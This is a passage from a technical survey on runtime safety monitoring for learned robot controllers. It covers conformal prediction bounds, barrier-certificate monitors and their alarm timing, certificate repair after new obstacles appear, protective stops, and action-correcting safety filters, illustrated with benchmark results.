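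*Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies this to the predicted positions of obstacles around a robot that balances on a ball. In general, for n recorded errors and a permitted miss rate α, the limit is the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. This requires α to be at least 1/(n + 1), so 99 runs can't support a miss rate below 1%.

The monitor draws a region of this size around the forecast and raises an alarm if the region touches the unsafe set. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), the monitor computes the smallest robustness degree of any trajectory inside the region, and a safety override takes over if that value is negative.

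The 95% guarantee applies to a single forecast. To cover ten future time steps with a total miss rate of 5%, engineers can allow 0.5% per step, but this takes at least 199 recorded runs and usually makes the regions larger. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) addresses a similar problem with state estimation errors by recording only the largest error in each run, so that a single limit covers all the sampling times of a new run.

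The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of runs that the engineers might have recorded. A deployed monitor uses one fixed set, which may happen to contain unusually small errors. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) therefore uses a stricter version that limits the miss rate for most individual sets. If engineers use the largest of 99 independent errors as their limit, the average miss rate is 1%, but for one set in twenty it exceeds 3%, the same 3/n as in the rule for clean runs.

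If a miss rate of 5% is correct, the monitor raises no alarm and the system then becomes unsafe in at most 5% of all runs. The percentage can be higher among runs without an alarm. If the monitor raises no alarm in 90% of runs, at most 5.6% of those runs become unsafe. If it raises no alarm in only 10% of runs, up to half of those could become unsafe.

Exchangeability is the hardest condition to meet after deployment. The recorded runs must come from the same closed-loop system as the future ones, so retraining the policy or letting a fallback controller intervene can invalidate the limit. Engineers can allow for a limited change by enlarging the regions. For example, if the change alters the probability of any event by at most 2 percentage points, a limit calibrated for 97% still covers at least 95% of new errors. But engineers have to know the size of the change, and they can't learn it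 from runs recorded beforehand. Cao and colleagues also object that these methods, unlike their own test, don't control the false-alarm rate when the monitor may stop at any time.

### A statistical test that does not reject

The test by Cao and colleagues limits the probability of an alarm when the certificate is valid, but it does not limit the probability of missing an invalid certificate. A monitor that always bets 0 has the same guarantee. Its score stays at 1, so it never raises an alarm whether or not the certificate is valid, and a run without an alarm gives no information about the certificate.

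A run without an alarm is stronger evidence that a certificate is valid if the monitor detects invalid certificates more often. The adaptive monitor detected them in about 47% of runs in the two experiments with invalid certificates. Suppose half of all certificates are invalid, and the monitor detects them at this rate and never raises a false alarm. After one run without an alarm, the probability that the certificate is invalid falls from 50% to about 35%. More such runs would lower it further, but only for faults like those in the experiments. If the system never visits the faulty region, the detection rate is zero and any number of runs without an alarm leaves the probability unchanged.

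Reversing the test to confirm the certificate would require the monitor to reject the hypothesis that the drift condition fails somewhere. No finite record can justify this without assumptions about unvisited states. The monitor could reject a narrower hypothesis, such as that the expected rise in B was at least 0.01 at every step of the run, but this would show only that the expected rise was below 0.01 at one or more steps.

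### New obstacles after deployment

Clean runs are evidence about the unsafe set that existed when they took place. Suppose someone later leaves a pallet on the track, 5 m in front of the wall. The cart is 10 m from the wall, moving at 8 m/s, and brakes fully, so B stays at 2 and the flow condition holds throughout. The cart hits the pallet at 4.9 m/s. If the monitor's unsafe set doesn't include the pallet, it raises no alarm, however many clean runs came before.

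The betting monitor also misses a new obstacle. The obstacle does not change how the system moves, so the increments of B up to the collision are the same as before. Engineers who know about the obstacle can tell without a run that the certificate has failed. At the front of the pallet, a cart moving at 4 m/s has B = 5 − 2 = 3, which violates the separation condition for the new unsafe set.

If engineers can model the obstacles in advance, they can include them in the certificate. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) does this with unsafe sets that change over time. For unforeseen obstacles that stay in place, Lv and colleagues repair the certificate inside a box around the obstacle. By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice its width on each side. The repair tries the cheapest change first:

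1. Keep the policy and all layers of the barrier network except the last. The barrier conditions are then linear in the last layer's weights, so a linear program can search for suitable weights. It checks a grid of states, with Lipschitz margins to cover the states in between.
2. If no weights work, also adjust the policy inside the box by gradient descent, and solve the linear program again after each adjustment.
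3. If that fails too, retrain both networks inside the box from scratch.

If the new certificate also fits the old one at the edge of the box, the repaired system is provably safe with respect to both the old and new obstacles.

The tests used two small non-linear systems, a pendulum and a car that has to climb out of a valley, and added five obstacles to each system, one at a time. The median repair took 29 seconds, but the first one for the pendulum took more than 15 minutes. Later repairs were usually faster because they could start from an earlier repaired certificate, and most needed only the linear program.

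Retraining both networks for the whole state space succeeded within the two-hour limit in only 3 of the 20 cases. In those three cases, the repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, which gives the reported average of 17.3. This average is weak evidence of typical speed. The stronger result is that the repair succeeded in the 17 cases where retraining did not. The 16.2% loss of reward is relative to the original policies, which had no guarantee for the new obstacles.

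Lv and colleagues also compared the repair with shielding, in which a monitor checks the policy's actions during every run and replaces unsafe ones. With three new obstacles in the first system, shielding took 573 seconds of computation over 200 runs, and 97% of the runs succeeded. The repairs took 96 seconds in total, and all runs succeeded. With one obstacle, shielding took about 1.3 seconds per run, while the repair took 68 seconds once, so the repair requires less computation in total after about 50 runs. If the obstacle disappears before then, shielding is the better choice, and Lv and colleagues recommend it for temporary changes.

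The repair can't begin until a perception system has found the obstacle, and the proof holds only if the obstacle's measured position is exact or engineers enlarge the unsafe set to allow for errors. The old certificate does not cover the obstacle while the repair is running, so a drone already flying towards it would need another way to stay safe for the next half minute or longer.

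## What an alarm shows, and whether it comes in time

An alarm can prove more than any number of clean runs, because one violation refutes a claim about all states. But most of the checks described so far test the certificate, which can be invalid even if the policy never causes an accident. An operator deciding whether to stop the machine needs to know whether the policy is dangerous and whether there is still time to act.

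### What each alarm establishes

The table assumes exact measurements and, except in the last row, a system without randomness.

| Alarm | What it shows about the certificate | What it shows about the policy |
|---|---|---|
| The system is in the unsafe set | Invalid for this policy, if B was positive at the start | Unsafe from this starting state |
| B is negative | Invalid for this policy, if B was positive at the start | Nothing on its own |
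| The flow condition fails at a visited state | Invalid for this policy | Nothing on its own |
| A check over the predicted region fails | Invalid somewhere in the region, if the check used the policy's own actions | Nothing on its own |
| The e-process reaches its threshold | Evidence that it is invalid | Nothing on its own |

A negative value of B is more informative when B is derived from physics. For the cart, it means that even full braking can no longer prevent the crash. When B is a trained network, a negative value has no such physical interpretation and may only mean that training put the edge of the certified set in the wrong place.

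When a check over a predicted region fails, Henzinger and colleagues conclude only that the conditions may fail on the actual trajectory. If the monitor requires every permitted action to meet the condition, a failed check shows even less, because the policy might never choose the action that breaks the condition, and the certificate could still be valid. Henzinger and colleagues also note that an incorrect certificate can be good enough in part of the state space.

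The e-process limits the probability of an alarm to 5% when the certificate is valid, but the probability that the certificate is valid after an alarm also depends on how common invalid certificates are. Suppose one certificate in a hundred is invalid, and the monitor raises an alarm in 47% of runs with an invalid certificate and 5% of runs with a valid one. In 10,000 runs, each with a different certificate, about 47 alarms come from invalid certificates and 495 from valid ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten is correct. If half of all certificates are invalid, about 90% of alarms are correct.

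### A correct alarm in a safe run

Suppose the cart starts 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s, coasts for 0.1 seconds and then brakes fully. The flow condition fails at the start, and CertPM raises an alarm at the next sample, when B has fallen from 2 to 1.2. Full braking then keeps B at 1.2, and the cart stops 1.2 m short of the wall. The alarm correctly showed that the flow condition had failed, but it was a false alarm if taken as a warning of a crash.

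The designers could avoid this alarm by letting B fall faster. If they replace the limit α(B) = B with α(B) = 7B, the condition holds throughout the run, because B falls at 8 m per second and 7B is never below 8.4. But the looser limit delays the alarm for a cart that never brakes. Its sampled values of B are 2, 1.2, 0.4 and −0.4, and the test first fails at the last of these, at 0.3 seconds. This is too late, because braking could have prevented the crash only until 0.25 seconds.

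No other limit solves this problem. At 0.1 seconds, the monitor has received the same two states whether the policy is about to brake or will keep coasting. A monitor that reads only the states must therefore warn in both cases or in neither. The next sample distinguishes the two cases, but by then only 0.05 seconds remain. Henzinger and colleagues call this conflict between timely warnings and few false alarms a fundamental challenge of runtime monitoring.

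False warnings of this kind were common in the drone benchmark from Yu and colleagues. Before the repair, the flow condition failed 54.6% of the time, while the drone was in the unsafe set only 6.0% of the time, so the drone was outside the unsafe set for at least 89% of the time the condition was failing. Some of those failures may have come shortly before a collision, but the averages don't show how many.

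### Unsafe runs under a valid certificate

In a system with random disturbances, even a crash doesn't show that the certificate is invalid. Suppose a drone in gusty wind is about to fly through a gap. It has a 10% chance of hitting the side, where B = 1, and a 90% chance of landing safely beyond the gap, where B = 0. If B = 0.1 before the gap, the expected next value is also 0.1, so the drift condition holds and the certificate is valid.

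How strongly a crash counts against the certificate depends on the run's starting state x₀. If the certificate is valid, the probability that the run becomes unsafe is at most B(x₀). When B(x₀) = 0.1, that probability can be as high as 10%, so one crash is not enough to reject the certificate at the 5% level. When B(x₀) = 0.01, it is at most 1%, so one crash is enough. Two crashes in two independent runs with B(x₀) = 0.1 are equally strong evidence, because the probability of both is also at most 1%.

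The operator may still want to ground the drone after the first crash, because a policy that crashes in 10% of flights is unacceptable for most purposes, even if its certificate predicted exactly that rate. Cao and colleagues point out that a system can approach the unsafe set without triggering an alarm if its movements are consistent with the drift condition. They do not count this as a failure, because their monitor tests the certificate and does not predict unsafe states.

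### Alarms and danger in two benchmarks

A monitor can raise alarms even when the system stays safe. Cao and colleagues tested System 2, an oscillator, with an added disturbance that made its certificate invalid. Of a million runs, 47.27% raised an alarm and none became unsafe. The alarms disappeared after the barrier function was retrained with no change to the system, so the error was in the old certificate.

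In System 3, which has a neural policy, 46.69% of runs raised an alarm and 42.88% became unsafe. When Cao and colleagues ended each run at its alarm, 22.69% still became unsafe, so stopping at the alarm prevented fewer than half of the unsafe runs. In 26.50% of all runs, an alarm sounded but stopping prevented nothing, mostly or entirely because the run would have stayed safe anyway.

Ending a simulated run is also an idealised response. A physical oscillator keeps moving after an alarm, so some runs counted as safe could have become unsafe in practice.

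### Stopping a robot arm at the alarm

Cao and colleagues also tested a more realistic response to alarms on a simulated robot arm. A pretrained vision-language-action policy called π₀.₅ had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. A state was unsafe if the arm had left a box-shaped workspace. When an alarm went off, a protective stop set the motion command to zero and locked the joint brakes.

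Each task had its own barrier function, trained on 20 runs without faults. Its input was the simulator's exact state, which a physical robot would have to estimate. Each of six faults was then tested from ten starting states per task, giving 180 faulty runs. Each run lasted up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds.

| Fault | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe without the stop | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
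| Movement commands rotated by 90° | 24 of 30 | 12 | 2 |
| Rotated by 137° | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Rotated by 180° | 25 | 24 | 5 |
| Rotated by 90°, small commands ignored | 24 | 12 | 0 |
| Constant push of 10 newtons | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant push of 25 newtons | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Total | 137 of 180 | 83 | 19 |

The stop prevented 64 of the 83 unsafe runs (77%). The other 73 alarms prevented nothing, including all 15 under the weaker push. The monitor raised no alarm in the 30 runs without a fault. By the rule for clean runs, this supports a false-alarm rate of at most about 10%.

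Most of the missed cases involved the drawer under the stronger push and the bowl under the two larger rotations. In these runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps (less than two seconds), before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence. Evaluating the barrier function and updating the score took only 0.43 ms per step, so computing speed was not the problem.

The number of missed cases also depends on the alarm boundary. The results above are for a boundary that starts low, which Cao and colleagues chose because missing an exit is a serious error on a robot. They repeated the test with a constant boundary and with one that starts high. All three boundaries use an α of 10% and end at a threshold of 10.

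| K · ln a | Threshold at the start | Limit on false alarms | Runs with an alarm | Unsafe with the stop | Tasks completed with the stop | Median time from alarm to exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.7 | 27% | 76.11% | 10.56% | 5.56% | 52 steps (2.6 s) |
| 0 | 10 | 10% | 72.78% | 22.22% | 5.56% | 64 steps (3.2 s) |
| 4 | 546 | 10% | 35.00% | 36.11% | 6.67% | 50.5 steps (2.5 s) |

Without the stop, 83 of the faulty runs (46.11%) became unsafe. With the highest boundary, the stop kept only 18 of these safe. Changing from the lowest boundary to the constant one removed only 6 alarms but made 21 more runs unsafe. At least 15 of those 21 runs therefore still had an alarm, but it came too late to keep them safe.

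Raising the threshold made the alarms worse as warnings of danger, although a higher threshold usually makes alarms rarer but more reliable. The share of alarms that prevented an exit fell from 47% to 33% and then to 29%. Faults that moved the arm quickly out of the workspace needed an early alarm, and the higher thresholds removed or delayed those alarms.

On the same run, the constant boundary cannot give more warning than the lowest one, even though its median in the last column is higher. The median covers only exits that had an earlier alarm, so it can rise when a higher boundary eliminates the shortest warnings.

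The stop barely affected task completion, which fell from 12 of the 180 runs to 10 with the lowest boundary, because the faults had already ruined most tasks. If a policy usually succeeds despite an invalid certificate, stopping at every alarm could prevent it from completing many tasks.

### The latest useful alarm

An alarm is useful only if the response takes effect while it can still help. While the cart coasts at 8 m/s, B falls by 8 m per second, so if full braking starts r seconds after the alarm, the alarm must come while B is at least 8r m. CertPM raises its alarm at B = 1.2 m. This is early enough if the brakes respond within 0.1 seconds, which requires B ≥ 0.8 m, but too late if they take 0.2 seconds, which requires B ≥ 1.6 m.

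The lookahead monitor includes the response time in its horizon. For the cart at 8 m/s, this would be the 2 seconds it needs to stop. After the alarm, the fallback controller takes the system along a different path from the one the policy would have taken, so the check must cover the fallback's path too. An enclosure that allows every permitted action covers it, but an extrapolation of the policy's recent motion might not. Henzinger and colleagues also warn that the fallback may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the certified set.

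PredPM is meant to warn earlier by estimating the time left. Yu and colleagues plotted its estimates for runs of the drone and the ship. The estimated time until B could become negative reached zero before the estimated time until a collision did, so a monitor that tracked the first estimate could have warned before the system became unsafe. The estimate for the flow condition produced more warnings than the other two. Yu and colleagues consider these warnings less serious and suggest a lower threshold for them.

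They conclude that PredPM could be well suited to use during deployment, but a few plotted runs are weak evidence for this. If B satisfies the separation condition, it must turn negative before the system enters the unsafe set, so any reasonably good barrier function would produce the two estimates in this order. To judge the warnings, an operator would need to know how many seconds they leave for a response and how often no collision follows, and the plots can't establish either.

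### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping is safe only if the system comes to rest in a safe state and that state remains safe. The cart meets this condition if it has enough room to brake and nothing else is on the track. A robot arm at rest can still be in the path of a moving object, and a car stopped on a motorway is in the path of the traffic behind it. For some systems, a zero command does not cause a stop at all, as with a drone, which falls when commanded to zero thrust.

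Switching to another controller avoids this problem if engineers have proved that the other controller keeps the system safe indefinitely. The barrier-based Simplex architecture is designed to switch while the baseline controller can still recover, so its alarm comes in time if the model is accurate. In the microgrid tests, it switched about three control periods before the violation. The switch shows only that waiting longer might make recovery impossible, not that the learned policy was about to fail. Yu and colleagues designed their method for cases without such a backup controller. In those cases, CertPM and PredPM can warn of danger, but the operator has no proven response.

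### Filters that correct every action

A barrier-based filter does not wait for an alarm. At each step it solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where u_policy is the action the policy proposed and u is the action the machine executes. If the proposed action meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. For the coasting cart with α(B) = B, the filter starts by braking at 3 m/s². It would do the same to the cart that was about to brake on its own.

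The filter needs information about how each action changes B, whereas CertPM and the betting monitor need only the observed values of B. If B is wrong, the filter enforces the wrong condition. The robot filters below therefore calculate B from the distance between simple shapes, such as ellipsoids, around parts of the robot and around the obstacles, instead of using a trained network. They still depend on correct obstacle positions.

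Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, use the policy network itself to identify the object the robot is about to grasp. The network has attention heads, which weight different parts of the input, and one of them reliably marked that object. The filter treats every other object as an obstacle and updates the obstacles' positions at each step. This takes 49 ms, just within the 50 ms available. For comparison, they also tested a filter that received the exact position of the designated obstacle at the start and never updated it.

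A filter that corrects only the next action can intervene too late to do so smoothly. It does nothing until that action would break the condition, and then has to make a large correction. The robot may take a long detour or get stuck. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, use the fact that π₀.₅ generates ten actions at a time by starting with random numbers and refining them in ten rounds. Their method works as follows:

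1. After each round, add up the planned movements to predict the next ten positions of the gripper.
2. Check that B keeps at least a tenth of its value from each position to the next.
3. If it doesn't, calculate the smallest change to the ten actions that restores the condition.
4. Give the corrected actions to the policy for the next round, so that it can adapt the rest of the movement.

The table shows results for the same π₀.₅ policy in simulated scenes from one family of benchmarks. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages over groups of tasks. The three studies define a collision differently, so rows from different studies are only roughly comparable.

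| Filter | Obstacles | Runs with a collision, without and with the filter | Tasks completed, without and with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal | mostly moving | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |
| Park and colleagues, positions updated | moving | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Same study, initial position only | moving | 76.3% → 70.8% | 69.4% → 63.5% |
| Same study, positions updated | stationary | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% |
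| Same study, initial position only | stationary | 82.3% → 20.8% | 56.4% → 70.4% |
| English and colleagues, next action only | stationary | 81.3% → 22.2% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| Same study, all ten actions | stationary | 81.3% → 17.2% | 50.9% → 81.6% |

Unlike the protective stop, the filters let the robot finish most of its tasks. With stationary obstacles they raised the completion rate, probably because collisions had often disrupted the task. Correcting all ten actions helped most on long tasks, where the robot completed 76.75%, compared with 43.75% with the single-action filter. Correcting all ten also made runs about 14% longer on average. English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, so their results do not include perception errors.

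Outdated obstacle positions weaken a filter, but how much varies between studies. In Park and colleagues' tests, the obstacles moved adversarially, and the filter that kept using their initial positions prevented few collisions. In Agarwal's simulation, the hazard moved 300 mm and then stopped. A filter that kept using the hazard's initial position still reduced collisions from 46.0% to 30.3%, while the system that tracked the hazard reduced them to 22.4%. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a related weakness in learned filters that must infer obstacle positions from images. These filters reduced collisions overall, but their collision rates remained high on two tasks.

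An average completion rate can also hide failures caused by the filter. In a version of Agarwal's system tested with stationary hazards, the filter raised the share of runs that avoided the hazard but did not complete the task from 1.50% to 21.94%. It corrected about a quarter of all steps, and the policy could not account for these corrections until it planned its next group of actions. The physical arm completed 11 of 16 tasks with the filter and 13 without it.

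Corrections can also push the robot into states that were rare in the policy's training data, where its next actions are less reliable. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having people demonstrate a task along different paths during data collection, such as curves to the left or right, instead of repeating the same movement. The total number of demonstrations stays the same.

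On a physical arm with obstacles in its usual path, policies trained this way and combined with a filter completed up to 90% of runs without a collision, compared with 0% for the nominal policies. Huang and colleagues also prove that the new demonstrations bring the training data closer to the states the robot encounters with the filter, provided the new demonstrations are closer to those states than the ordinary demonstrations are. Nobody can check this condition before deployment, because those states depend on the policy, the filter and the obstacles.

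Huang and colleagues contrast filters with a method that brakes along the planned path. Braking keeps the robot in familiar states, but the robot can't complete the task if an obstacle blocks the path permanently.

A filter still needs a fallback for when no action meets all the conditions. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm, which is risky if the obstacle is moving towards it. Agarwal's system lets the policy's original action through, which leaves the robot unprotected.
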